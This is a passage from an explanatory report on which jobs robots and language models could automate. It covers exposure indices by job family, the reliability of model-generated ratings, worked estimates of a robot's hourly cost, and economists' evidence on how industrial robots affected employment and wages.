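Sartor and colleagues also compare average scores for job families with scores for exposure to language models, which Seamans had calculated earlier with Edward Felten and Manav Raj using a similar method. Positive numbers mean above-average exposure.

| Job family | Robots | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
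| Farming, fishing and forestry | 1.07 | −0.96 |
| Transportation and material moving | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Production | 0.98 | −0.80 |
| Installation and repair | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| Building and grounds maintenance | 0.69 | −1.12 |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.22 | −0.77 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Healthcare support | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Personal care and service | −0.06 | −0.34 |
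| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Sales | −1.00 | 0.62 |
| Legal | −1.43 | 1.39 |
| Education and library | −1.45 | 1.02 |

Janitors and maids belong to building and grounds maintenance, the sixth most exposed job family. Anthropic's key findings don't mention cleaners, but its scale gives a rough idea of where they would fall. Robots already scrub hospital floors, so that task rates at least E2, and robot vacuums work in ordinary homes. Cleaning a bathroom in an unfamiliar house is harder to automate. Household robots still fail at many long chores or need an operator, and Anthropic counts only autonomous machines as robots. A home cleaner is therefore probably less exposed today than an office cleaner who mostly cleans floors, even though both use similar abilities.

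The exposure of home care aides is harder to estimate. They would normally count as healthcare support, which has an average score. But the figure for that family covers only 2.1 million workers, less than half the number of home care aides alone, so it must leave out most or all of them, probably because the comparison dropped 92 occupations whose official codes had changed. Aides do housework, as cleaners do, but they also bathe, dress and talk with the people they care for, as nurses do. Since nursing is among the least exposed jobs in Anthropic's study, a reasonable guess is that robots could do some of an aide's housework and very little of the personal care.

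Cooks belong to the food preparation job family, which scores slightly above average for exposure. Cooks alone may score higher, because the family also includes waiters and hosts, who spend more of their time talking to customers. Few households would redesign a kitchen around a robot, but the owner of a fast-food chain can, so jobs there are at real risk if their tasks are rated E1.

Childcare workers fall under personal care and service, a group whose exposure to robots is just below average. Anthropic describes the work that neither robots nor language models can do as highly interpersonal or as needing physical skills that robots lack, and looking after a toddler fits both descriptions.

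### Language models and robots threaten different jobs

The two columns of the table rank the 22 job families in nearly opposite order. Sartor and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.93 between the columns, and construction is both the most exposed to robots and the least exposed to language models. Evidence on language models' performance shows a similar pattern. In worker evaluations by Mertens and colleagues, which Sartor and colleagues reuse, language models completed about 12 percent of construction tasks acceptably without human edits, compared with 52 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs.

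Robots therefore extend exposure to new work more than they increase the exposure of work that language models already affect. Anthropic estimates that about 80 percent of working time is exposed to language models, robots or both. Robots account for 34 points of that, so 46 points must be exposed to language models alone, and the remaining 20 percent of working time is exposed to neither. At most 12 of those 20 points can be physical work, because robots can do all but 12 points of physical work. The rest must be mostly interpersonal.

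Exposure to robots and AI also differs by place. Nationally, 18 percent of US workers are in industries with high robot exposure, compared with 43 percent in industries with high AI exposure. The share for robots is 24 percent in Kentucky and 12 percent in New York state. In New York City, 58 percent of workers are in industries highly exposed to AI. These percentages depend on the cutoff for "high" exposure, which is half a standard deviation above the average industry, so they are useful for comparing places but not for counting threatened jobs.

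Official figures on AI exposure can mislead people about which jobs are exposed to robots. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) sorts occupations into four groups, from low to very high. According to Nordqvist, the categories draw on five outside measures, two of which come from records of how people use AI systems, and a low rating means that a job's tasks don't match well what current AI can do. Such measures cover mostly software, so a low rating gives a plumber or a cleaner very little information about robots.

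### How reliable are the ratings?

Both studies use language models for work that panels of people used to do more slowly. For *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, AI experts each rated the five most important tasks in five occupations, on a scale from not automatable today to completely automatable today. The researchers then used a statistical method to combine the 4,599 ratings while accounting for each expert's rating habits. Sartor and colleagues collected 16,640 ratings from one small model.

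They checked those ratings in several ways. The four roles gave nearly identical occupation scores, with correlations above 0.998, but this is weak evidence because the same model produced all four sets. Comparing the ratings with those of a second model, Qwen3-14B, is a better test. The two models agreed only moderately on individual pairs of capability and ability (a correlation of 0.81) but closely on occupations (0.98). Seven people also rated 50 of the pairs. They ranked the pairs similarly to the first model, with a correlation of 0.76, but rated 82 percent of them as more closely related than it did.

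A language model can apparently get the order of the scores roughly right but their level wrong. Sartor and colleagues cite a separate study by Lyu and Thompson that found the same thing, and advise readers to treat their own scores as a ranking. This makes it hard to interpret the index as an upper bound on where automation could affect work, as they describe it. A score of 0.69 has no unit, so it can't be an upper bound on a number of jobs.

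The problem is more serious for Anthropic, whose best-known result is an absolute figure, 74 percent. If Claude somewhat overestimates what robots can do, that figure could be far too high even though the ranking of jobs might hardly change. Nakamura (2026), in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, notes that Claude also estimated how long tasks take and how much they cost, and sometimes inferred what robots can do from examples of similar tasks. Such inferences matter most for household chores, where similar-looking tasks can differ a lot in difficulty. For example, a robot that can fold a towel may not be able to fold a fitted sheet.

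It is also unclear how much the robotics part of Sartor and colleagues' index adds. They built a crude alternative that ignores robots, scoring each of O*NET's 19 physical and psychomotor abilities as 1 and every other ability as 0. Its ranking has a correlation of 0.93 with the full index, so the index mostly measures how physical a job is. That explains why the choice of model hardly matters for the ranking, but it also means the index is little help in predicting which physical jobs robots will take over first.

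The same problem affects their test of which capabilities matter most. Removing any single capability moves the average occupation by no more than 2.5 percentile points, while removing all four that involve handling objects moves it by 11.6 points. Removing touch and force sensing has the smallest effect of the 16, at 0.4 points, although Brooks considers touch essential to dexterity. This finding doesn't really conflict with his view, because the test measures how many jobs use a capability, not how badly robots lack it. The index also adds capabilities up separately, so it can't represent a task that needs vision and touch at the same time, as most housework does.

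Finally, the lists of tasks are incomplete. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes TaskNet, a Stanford project that interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O*NET. Leaving tasks out could bias exposure in either direction. My guess is that it makes jobs look more exposed than they are, since the tasks people forget to write down are often small adjustments to unexpected situations, which robots are bad at.

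### What happened to earlier predictions

In the most famous prediction of this kind, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated the probability that computers could take over each occupation, and concluded that 47 percent of US employment was at risk. Their paper came out in 2013 and was published in a journal in 2017. OODA Loop's *No, AI Robots Won't Take All Our Jobs* cites the figure as a warning that deserves scepticism. Total US employment has grown since 2013, so anybody who read the 47 percent as a forecast of job losses was badly wrong. The growth doesn't strictly refute Frey and Osborne, because they were estimating what technology could do and didn't commit to a date.

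Predictions about which jobs would move abroad also held up poorly. One well-known study classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later most of those jobs had healthy employment growth, according to Anthropic's report on labour market impacts. According to the same report, the government's occupational forecasts have done little better than extending past trends in a straight line.

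In 2019, Michael Webb measured exposure by how much the text of robot patents overlaps with descriptions of job tasks. Looking at past changes, he found that occupations exposed to industrial robots had lost employment and wages. His scores mostly reflect programmed machines for repetitive factory work. Even so, across the 332 occupations that all three measures cover, they have a correlation of 0.79 with those of Sartor and colleagues and 0.70 with Anthropic's. Embodied agents are supposed to be good at different things from welding arms, so the newer rankings might have been expected to differ more from his. Perhaps the same jobs are exposed to both, but it seems at least as likely that all three measures mainly detect physical work.

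The evidence on how exposure relates to adoption is better for generative AI than for robots. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of US workers and found that exposure scores explain some of the variation in who uses generative AI, but far from all. In most of the occupations and tasks where people use it, fewer than half of the workers do. Exposure scores will probably predict the use of robots even less well, because a chatbot costs little to try and needs no space, while an employer who wants a robot has to buy it, install it and often rearrange the building.

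## When does a robot cost less than the person it would replace?

Robots currently rarely cost less than the people they would replace. Anthropic estimates that existing robots could do the work in 34 percent of US working hours, but could do only 0.3 percent of job tasks for no more than a person would cost. The estimate is based mainly on robots in factories, warehouses and vehicles. Nobody has published comparable figures for robots in homes, but a rough calculation from one company's subscription price suggests that a household humanoid could cost about as much as a human cleaner if several generous assumptions hold.

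### How Anthropic estimated the cost

According to Nakamura, Anthropic compared the cost of a person with the yearly cost of having robots do the same amount of work, including purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. A robot that works at half a person's speed therefore looks about twice as expensive as its price suggests, unless it also works longer hours. Anthropic held wages and the content of jobs fixed.

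Robots can do nearly all of the work of packing, and 최 lists it among the occupations where they can compete on cost. A packer stands in one place and repeats similar motions all day, so an employer can keep a robot busy and spread its cost over many boxes.

Automating all of a welder's tasks would cost about five times as much as employing the welder, although robots have welded car bodies for decades. A robot with cameras and AI can make the weld, but a welder also moves large parts into position, climbs ladders and inspects the finished work. Each of these extra tasks may need its own equipment, which then sits idle for most of the day.

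The welding example also suggests how the 0.3 percent figure could be misleading. An employer doesn't have to automate the whole job. If a robot makes the easy welds on a production line and a person does the rest, the employer may save money even though replacing the welder entirely would be far too expensive. Many existing industrial robots work like this.

That may partly explain why Thunder Said Energy, an energy research consultancy, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In its industrial case studies, robots cut process costs by 50 percent and paid for themselves in 1.5 years on average. It concludes that robots make economic sense wherever they can displace labour for about $100,000 per full-time worker, and that the main limit is their capability rather than their cost.

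Both could be right. Companies install robots where they expect a profit and rarely publicise the projects that failed, so case studies mostly cover the best uses rather than the average task. The payback time also depends on the wage. A $100,000 machine pays for itself in 1.5 years only if it saves about $67,000 a year. Replacing a home care aide on the median wage of $16.78 an hour would save about $35,000 a year, so the payback would take almost three years even if the robot cost nothing to run. Low pay makes the work of cleaners and aides less attractive to automate, even if robots can do it.

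### Why one robot can cost $2 or $51 an hour

Published estimates of a robot's hourly cost range from $2 to nearly $51. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026), written with Navin Chaddha, argues that a multitrillion-dollar market depends on the answer. Jornal 24 Horas' *Robôs industriais podem custar de US$ 2 a US$ 40 por hora* (2026) traces the $2 figure to the consultancy Roland Berger, which counted electricity, software, connectivity and scheduled maintenance but not buying or leasing the robot. JPMorgan estimates $10 to $12, and early industrial deployments have cost more than $35. *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026) cites a public filing that puts one warehouse robot at nearly $51 an hour on a single shift.

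Most of this range can come from a single robot used in different ways. The website Live in the Future breaks down the annual cost of a $100,000 robot:

- $20,000 for the hardware, spread over five years
- $15,000 for maintenance
- $3,850 for software and cloud services
- $482 for electricity

It divides the total by roughly 7,700 hours, or about 22 hours a day for 350 days a year, and gets $5.11 an hour. Few workplaces could use a robot that much. The table below keeps the same costs but varies the hours and speed.

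| Hours worked per year | Cost at a person's speed | Cost at half a person's speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7,700 (almost continuous) | $5 | $10 |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | $10 | $20 |
| 2,000 (one shift) | $20 | $39 |

The bottom row somewhat overstates the cost, since a robot that works less probably needs less maintenance. But the breakdown leaves out installation and supervision. A supervisor paid $30 an hour to watch five robots would add $6 to the cost of each robot-hour.

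Live in the Future also calculates that a robot priced at $37,000 would cost $2.04 an hour, and treats the match with Roland Berger's $2 as confirmation. It isn't, because one figure includes the purchase of the robot and the other leaves it out. (The site's own breakdown gives $2.24 at that price, if software costs stay the same.)

Who pays for a robot's idle hours depends on the contract. Minevich's article describes the business as selling labour instead of robots. A company that rents out robots by the hour can keep them busy by moving them between customers, but a household that owns one can't.

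### Will prices fall fast enough?

According to 최, Anthropic's projection assumes that robot prices keep falling by about 3 percent a year, as they have in the past. At that rate, robots would become cost-competitive for 10 percent of job tasks in about 40 years, when they would be about 70 percent cheaper. A 20 percent price cut, which would take a little over seven years, would raise the cost-competitive share only to about 0.8 percent of working hours.

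Humanoid prices seem to be falling much faster than 3 percent a year. Live in the Future cites the market research firm IDTechEx, which puts the average price of a humanoid at $114,700 in 2024 and projects $37,000 for 2030, a drop of about 17 percent a year. If the full cost of every kind of robot fell that quickly, Anthropic's 10 percent would be reached in six or seven years instead of 40. 1X already sells NEO for $20,000, and Tesla's target price for Optimus is the same.

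There are several reasons not to simply replace 40 years with seven. The average price can fall because buyers switch to smaller and weaker models, even if no individual model gets cheaper. Most of the IDTechEx decline is still a projection, and a target price may not be met. New products often fall in price quickly at first and more slowly later, while the 3 percent trend presumably reflects machines that manufacturers have refined for decades.

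Installation and supervision are a bigger obstacle. If they made up 40 percent of the cost of automating a task, even a free robot would cut the total by only 60 percent, less than the 70 percent the projection requires. Cheaper humanoids might reduce installation costs if they can work in buildings designed for people, but reducing supervision costs requires better AI.

Production volume is another way to check the trend, because manufacturing costs tend to fall with cumulative output rather than with time. Humanoids are too new to have a reliable rate, so this estimate assumes that costs fall by 20 percent each time cumulative production doubles. A 70 percent drop then takes about five and a half doublings, or 44 times the starting output. Starting from the 15,000 humanoids that Barclays estimates companies deployed in 2025, cumulative production would have to reach about 660,000. A few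 large factories could build that many within several years if there were buyers.

So far there is little sign of production at this scale. *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* (Alexander, 2026) describes Optimus as in early production in November 2026.

The 40-year figure is therefore best read as an estimate of how long it would take if robots became cheaper at the historical rate but no more capable. Nakamura notes that Anthropic also ran a scenario with faster progress. Capability matters because a software update that doubles a robot's working speed immediately halves the cost of its work, while a 3 percent annual price decline takes about 23 years to do the same.

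### A household example

For a household, the useful number is the cost of getting as much acceptable work done as a person would do in an hour. It can be written as

$$\frac{F/H + m\,w}{s\,q}$$

where *F* is the monthly fee for the robot, *H* the hours it works in a month, *m* the share of that time when somebody teleoperates it, *w* the operator's hourly wage, *s* its speed relative to a person and *q* the share of its work that is good enough. The top of the fraction is the cost of an hour of robot time, and the bottom converts robot time into human-equivalent time.

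The only real figure in this example is the $499 a month for which 1X offers a subscription to its NEO robot. The other inputs are invented. The robot works 60 hours a month, and an operator earning $10 an hour controls it for a quarter of those hours. It works at 40 percent of a person's speed, and 80 percent of its work is acceptable.

1. The fee comes to $499 / 60, or $8.32 per robot-hour.
2. The operator adds 0.25 × $10, or $2.50, which makes $10.82.
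3. An hour of robot time is worth 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32 hours of a person's work.
4. $10.82 / 0.32 is about $34 per human-equivalent hour.

Without any teleoperation, the robot would cost about $26 an hour. US households pay cleaners very roughly $25 to $50 an hour, depending on the city and whether they use an agency, so the robot's cost would be within that range. The cleaner would also do jobs that the robot can't.

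The result is sensitive to the guesses. Each row below changes one input and keeps the rest.

| Change | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
| --- | --- |
| None | $34 |
| No teleoperation | $26 |
| Operator earns $25 an hour | $46 |
| Operator controls the robot all the time | $57 |
| Robot works only 25 hours a month | $70 |
| Robot works 200 hours a month | $16 |

The row for 25 hours is probably the most relevant to people who now pay for cleaning. In 25 hours a month, the robot does as much as a cleaner does in eight, or about two hours a week, and it costs far more than the cleaner. The subscription makes sense only for someone with a lot of housework to hand over, and most of that work is currently unpaid. A household that uses NEO for 200 hours a month gets the equivalent of 64 hours of human housework, and few families would have paid for that much. At these prices, robots would therefore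 take over more unpaid than paid work.

Buying the robot instead of subscribing doesn't change the monthly cost much. Spread over five years, $20,000 is $333 a month. If maintenance costs 15 percent of the price each year, as in Live in the Future's breakdown, that adds $250 a month, and the total of $583 is higher than the subscription.

With these inputs, the operator spends 0.25 / 0.32 hours, or 47 minutes, on every hour of cleaning that the robot replaces, so each of those hours would still cost about $7.80 in wages even if 1X gave the robot away. Tau Robotics, which assigns an operator to every robot, is much further from breaking even. Its customers in San Francisco pay about $30 an hour, which at the speed and quality assumed here comes to $47 per human-equivalent hour if the price covers the usual two robots, and $94 if it covers only one.

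The formula overstates the robot's value by treating bad work as merely worthless, when it can be worse than that. Somebody has to find the greasy plate in the cupboard and wash it again, and a broken dish costs money. The formula also leaves out the time the owner spends scheduling chores and checking the results. But it leaves out some benefits too. A robot can work at night, and if it really works alone, the owner never has to be home for a cleaner. Some people would pay extra not to have a stranger in the house, though others would pay extra not to have a camera there.

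### What higher wages would do

Whether a robot is cost-competitive depends on the ratio of its cost to a worker's, so a 25 percent rise in labour costs improves the ratio as much as a 20 percent cut in robot costs. Anthropic estimates that such a cut would raise the cost-competitive share from 0.3 to about 0.8 percent, so a general 25 percent wage increase should raise it by about as much.

A higher minimum wage would raise only the lowest wages, so it would affect cleaners, packers and aides more than welders. By the calculation above, it should have the largest effect on packing, where robots can already do nearly all of the work at close to a person's cost. It should have little effect on bathroom cleaning, since no realistic wage increase makes up for a robot that can't do the job.

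Teleoperation weakens the link between minimum wages and automation. If the operator works under the same minimum wage as the cleaner, a $1 increase makes the cleaner $1 an hour more expensive and, with the inputs in the household example, the robot $0.78 more expensive, so the robot gains an advantage of only $0.22 an hour. If the operator works in another country, the robot's cost doesn't change, and the increase gives employers a reason both to automate the work and to move it abroad.

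Wages can also fall. If robots displace many packers, the packers will compete for other jobs and some will accept lower pay, which makes those jobs less profitable to automate. Anthropic's calculation holds wages fixed, so it leaves out this effect, which would slow automation but leave workers worse off.

### Fast and slow forecasts

RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, claims that robots are already approaching cost parity with people across much of the global economy. It expects physical automation to be very fast because sensors, computing, actuators (the motors that move a robot's joints) and batteries have all become good enough at the same time, so the supply of labour can grow as fast as factories can build and train robots. It argues that people are now in the position of working horses, which cars replaced on the road within about 15 years.

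A $100,000 robot costs about $5 an hour if it works almost without a break at a person's speed. That is well below US wages but above wages in many poorer countries. Few robots work that much or that fast, so claims of cost parity with human workers are weak. The analogy with cars replacing horses has a related problem, since cars were already faster than the horses they replaced, while household robots are still slower than people.

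RethinkX's point about supply is harder to dismiss. Ten percent of US working hours is the work of roughly 16 million people, and replacing them would take about 16 million robots if each worked two shifts a day at half a person's speed. If production started from 15,000 humanoids in 2025 and doubled every year, manufacturers would have built that many by about 2035. Production would have to double ten times in a row, all the robots would have to go to the United States, and none could wear out, which are extreme assumptions. Still, manufacturing alone doesn't rule out a much faster pace than Anthropic's 40 years.

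Robot makers also give short timelines. Koch, for example, says Tau's robots will work without technicians in two or three years. The companies know their own machines best, but they also need to attract investors and customers, and Tesla has already had to delay Optimus.

Anthropic expects robots to spread slowly, mostly because of cost, though it adds that capabilities, regulation and people's preferences will hold them back even where they are cheap. It expects physical automation to appear first in transport and logistics, where robots already work. Nakamura argues more generally that a company can copy software to every customer at once, but somebody has to build, install and maintain each robot. Goldberg's estimate of about a decade for home cleaning is based on what robots can do, not what they cost.

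Much of the disagreement is about whether better AI can make robots do more work per hour without making them more expensive. In the household example, if the fee stays at $499 and the hours at 60, but the robot works at 80 percent of a person's speed, does 95 percent of its work acceptably and needs an operator 2 percent of the time, the cost falls from $34 to about $11 an hour. That is less than the median home care aide earns. Software could plausibly deliver the last two improvements within a few years, given how quickly AI has advanced. The higher speed is more doubtful, because it also depends on motors and hands, and on how fast a heavy machine can safely move around people.

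## What did industrial robots do to jobs and wages?

Industrial robots reduced employment and wages in the parts of the United States that adopted the most of them. In Germany, new service jobs made up for the factory jobs lost to robots. Companies that buy robots usually hire more people, while their competitors shrink. These findings are economists' best evidence on how physical automation affects workers, and nearly all of it comes from factories. Household robots are too new and rare for similar studies.

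### How the shift-share design works

Simply comparing towns with many robots to towns with few would be misleading. A struggling car plant might buy robots to cut costs, and its town would then have both robots and job losses, even if the robots didn't cause the losses. A booming plant might buy robots and hire people at the same time because it has more orders than it can fill.

There is also a data problem. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, counts robots by country and industry but not by town. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, dealt with both problems by using a shift-share design, which combines changes in each industry (the shifts) with the local mix of industries (the shares). They divided the continental United States into 722 commuting zones, areas in which most residents also work, and then took these steps:

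1. For each of 19 industries, they calculated how many robots US companies had added per thousand workers, after subtracting the number they would have added just to keep up with growing output.
2. For each commuting zone, they looked up the share of workers in each industry in 1990, before robots became common.
3. They multiplied the two numbers for each industry and added up the results, which gave the zone's exposure to robots.
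4. They calculated exposure again with robot data from Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics, and with local employment shares from 1970.
5. They used the European version to predict US exposure, and then compared the predicted exposure with changes in employment and wages between 1990 and 2007. They controlled for the zones' demographics, manufacturing share, routine jobs and Chinese imports.

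In symbols, the exposure of zone *c* is

$$E_c = \sum_i \ell_{ci} A_i$$

where *ℓ<sub>ci</sub>* is the share of the zone's workers in industry *i* and *A<sub>i</sub>* is the number of robots that the industry added per thousand workers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that carmakers added 80 robots per thousand workers and plastics companies added 10. A town with 5 percent of its workers in cars and 10 percent in plastics has an exposure of 0.05 × 80 + 0.10 × 10 = 5. A town with the same share in plastics but no workers in cars has an exposure of 1.

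The European data serve as an instrument, a variable that predicts US robot adoption but has no other connection with US jobs. A labour dispute in Ohio doesn't lead Italian factories to buy robots, so the prediction in step 5 excludes US adoption caused by such a dispute. The method fails if something else affected the same industries in both Europe and the US and also reduced US employment.

### Jobs lost per robot

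One more robot per thousand workers reduced a commuting zone's employment rate (the share of the population with a private-sector job) by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77 percent, compared with other zones. In the invented example, the employment rate in the town with the car plant would end up about 1.6 points lower than in the other town.

A thousand workers correspond to roughly 1,700 people, so one robot per thousand workers is about 0.6 robots per thousand people. A fall of 0.39 points means 3.9 fewer jobs per thousand people, or 6.5 jobs lost per robot (3.9 / 0.6). Acemoglu and Restrepo round this to six, while Dizikes (2020), in *How many jobs do robots really replace?*, gives 6.6.

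The national effect is smaller than the local one because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods and from the profits of companies that use robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. That is a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 jobs for the roughly 120,000 robots that US companies added between 1993 and 2007.

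These national estimates are the most widely quoted numbers, but they depend partly on a model. A comparison between zones can only detect differences between them. If cheaper cars had created the same number of jobs in every zone, the comparison would not have detected those jobs. To account for such effects, Acemoglu and Restrepo made assumptions about trade between zones, and assumed that robots reduce costs by about 30 percent and that each robot does the work of three people in the tasks it takes over. The result changes little when they vary these assumptions within reasonable ranges, but they advise more caution about the national estimates than about the local ones.

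About a third of the fall in local employment was in manufacturing. Much of the rest was in construction, retail and personal services, where demand fell because people in the area had less to spend. For example, a welder who loses a job at a car plant may stop paying a cleaner. Employment fell more for men than for women, and women lost jobs mostly outside manufacturing. About three quarters of the people who ended up without work stopped looking for it.

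According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, rising Chinese imports reduced the employment rate about 2.5 times as much as industrial robots did.

The estimates also depend on the period. Each row below gives the local effect of one more robot per thousand workers.

| Period | Employment rate (percentage points) | Hourly wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1990–2007 | −0.39 | −0.8% |
| 1990–2014 | −0.25 | −1.1% |
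| 2000–2007 | −0.59 | −1.2% |
| 2000–2014 | −0.34 | −1.6% |

Extending the period to 2014 makes the employment effect smaller and the wage effect larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that employers in the affected zones may have hired some people back as wages fell. An earlier version of the study (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) gave a range of 0.18 to 0.34 points for the national employment effect, and the published figure is near the bottom of that range.

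Acemoglu and Restrepo also applied their estimates to two forecasts by the Boston Consulting Group. If the world's stock of robots quadrupled by 2025, the US employment rate would fall by about 1 percentage point over the decade, and if the stock grew less than threefold, by about 0.6 points. US robot density seems to have followed the slower path, at least at first. It rose from 149 robots per 10,000 industrial workers in 2014 to 255 in 2020 (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025, *Robots and Workers*), a pace that would multiply it by about 2.5 in a decade.

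### Criticisms of the design

The main weakness of the US study is that it depends heavily on the car industry. The share of workers in that industry explains 67 percent of the variation in exposure between zones, and the industry accounts for 50 to 90 percent of the weight in the main estimates, depending on the specification. To a large extent, the study compares places that make cars with places that don't. Anything else that hurt traditional car towns after 1990, such as competition from new foreign-owned plants in the South, could look like an effect of robots.

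Acemoglu and Restrepo found that between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread, employment in the zones that later became exposed changed in about the same way as elsewhere. Exposure through the car industry and exposure through all other industries had similar effects. Leaving out the most exposed 1 percent of zones, mostly in Michigan, made the employment effect larger. These checks make it unlikely that the whole result comes from some other problem in Detroit. But the 1970 to 1990 comparison would miss a problem that started in the 1990s, so some doubt remains about the size of the effect.

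Shocks that hit both Europe and the United States could undermine the instrument. Chinese competition is the most obvious one, but it does not seem to explain the result, because manufacturing industries that adopted more robots tended to face a smaller rise in Chinese imports. The choice of controls matters more. The employment effect is about 30 percent smaller without a control for light manufacturing (textiles, paper and printing), which was declining for unrelated reasons.

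Another criticism is that the estimates may be less precise than they appear. Two zones with large car plants experience the same shocks, so the 722 zones are not 722 independent pieces of evidence, and there are only 19 industries. The economists Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel proposed a correction for this, and when Acemoglu and Restrepo applied it, their margins of error hardly changed.

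The design also assumes that an industry's robots are spread evenly across its workers, but they aren't. *Robot Adoption at German Plants* reports that only 1.55 percent of German plants, and 8.22 percent of manufacturing plants, used robots in 2018. Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues (2023), in *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments*, found that robot use depends much more on a plant's size than on its age. Two towns with the same industries could therefore have very different numbers of robots. Random errors in the assumed number of robots don't bias the results much, but large plants may have had other troubles, and the estimated effect of robots could include the effects of those troubles.

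The most direct challenge comes from the economists John Chung and Yong Suk Lee, who studied the United States from 2005 to 2016. ITIF's *Each Industrial Robot Installed in Recent Years Created Between 13 and 16 Jobs* (2023) reports their finding that robots reduced employment and wages at first, but that the effect later turned positive, with 13 to 16 additional jobs per robot. ITIF is a think tank that generally favours new technology, though the paper appeared in an academic journal. Its result is hard to reconcile with Acemoglu and Restrepo's negative estimate for 2000 to 2014, which covers many of the same years.

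Thirteen jobs gained per robot is a lot for a machine that Acemoglu and Restrepo price at $44,000 to $88,000 before installation. More plausibly, the places that bought robots after the 2008 recession were also the places where manufacturing recovered. Some of their new jobs may also have displaced jobs in other regions. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat 3.3 jobs lost per robot as a constant.

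### Results from Europe

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels were the first to use the IFR's data in this way. In *Robots at Work* (2018), they compared industries across 17 countries and found that robots raised productivity without reducing total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of employment fell. The IFR relies on this study when it argues that robots are good for workers. Its *Impact of Robots* (2026) attributes roughly 10 percent of GDP growth in advanced economies to robots. Even if that is right, some workers can become worse off while the economy grows.

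Germany is a useful comparison because it has far more robots per worker than the United States. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applies the shift-share design to German counties between 1994 and 2014 and uses social security records to follow individual workers. Robots displaced factory workers there too, although the effect was about half as large as in the United States. A draft of the study, *German Robots*, puts the loss at two manufacturing jobs per robot. New service jobs, especially in services that local businesses buy, fully offset the lost factory jobs.

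People who already worked in the factories mostly kept their jobs. Many moved to new tasks in the same plant, often with better pay and less routine work. The job losses came from factories hiring fewer young people, who started their careers in services instead. More of them went to university rather than into vocational training, so Dauth and colleagues think robots may even have helped them in the long run.

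Existing workers who had to leave their plant lost income and did not easily recover. In the draft, the workers who stayed also accepted lower wages in exchange for job security. In the 2021 version, they gained, and average earnings hardly changed. The evidence on employment in Germany is therefore stronger than the evidence on pay.

Strong unions may partly explain why Germany did better. Dauth and colleagues found that displacement happened mainly in places with weak unions, which suggests that strong unions pushed employers to retrain people instead of replacing them. German manufacturers also export heavily, so some of the jobs lost to robots may have been in competing factories abroad, and a study of Germany would not count those losses.

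### Why studies of firms and regions disagree

Studies of individual companies usually find that robots create jobs. The World Economic Forum's *How Does Using Robots in Manufacturing Impact Employment?* (2020) describes a French study by Acemoglu and others in which companies that adopted robots added workers, although workers' share of company income fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. But when the adoption rate among a company's competitors rose by 10 points, the company's own employment fell by 2.5 percent.

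Suppose an industry employs 100,000 people, and companies with a fifth of its sales and workers install robots. If those companies then increase employment by 10 percent, they add 2,000 jobs. By the French estimate, employment at the other companies falls by 5 percent, which is 4,000 jobs. A study of only the adopters would correctly find that they added jobs, even though the industry as a whole lost 2,000.

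Each kind of comparison includes some of the consequences and misses others:

| Comparison | What it includes | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies with and without robots | Growth at the adopters | Jobs lost at competitors |
| Industries | Adopters and their competitors | Shops, services and other industries |
| Regions | Local shops and services too | Benefits to the rest of the country |
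| Countries | Nearly all domestic effects | Jobs lost abroad, and it is hard to separate robots from other national differences |

New studies of plants have the same limitation. Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025), in *Robots and Work*, compared US manufacturing plants that adopted robots with similar plants in the same industry and labour market that didn't, from 2010 to 2022. The adopters posted about 150 percent more job advertisements, had 15 percent more employees, and asked for more technical skills, such as design and maintenance.

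The plants without robots lost employment, however, and Adrianto and colleagues attribute the loss to competition from the adopters. The 15 percent gap therefore doesn't measure job creation. If the adopters grew by 8 percent and their competitors shrank by 6 percent, the gap would be about 15 percent, but the industry could still have lost jobs overall.

British plants show a similar pattern. According to the trade magazine Drives & Controls (2026), researchers at the London School of Economics found that the share of plants using robots doubled to about 8 percent between 2014 and 2023. They concluded that "productivity effects dominate displacement at the firm level". This conclusion does not extend to employment in the whole economy.

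Company studies also have trouble separating cause and effect. A company with a surge in orders will often buy robots and hire people at the same time, so some of the growth at adopters would have happened without robots. The studies therefore overstate the gains from adopting robots, even before counting the effects on competitors.

### Which workers gained and which lost

In the newest large study, Acemoglu and colleagues followed individual workers by linking Dutch tax records to customs data on robot imports between 2009 and 2020. Only 218 of the 46,914 firms in their sample adopted robots, but these were large and employed almost 7 percent of the workers. Compared with similar firms, the adopters increased output by about 15 percent and total hours worked by about 4 percent.

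The effect on wages depended on the work people did. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish workers whose tasks robots can take over from everyone else. They define the first group in three ways: blue-collar workers with routine tasks, workers in occupations that robots can replace (such as welders and painters), and workers with little education. The table gives the change in hourly wages after an employer adopted robots.

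| Affected group | Affected workers | Other workers | Affected, same person over time | Others, same person over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine blue-collar | −5.3% | +3.5% | −0.8% | +1.5% |
| Replaceable occupation | −5.9% | +3.3% | −1.4% | +1.4% |
| Little education | −6.7% | +5.0% | −1.3% | +1.8% |

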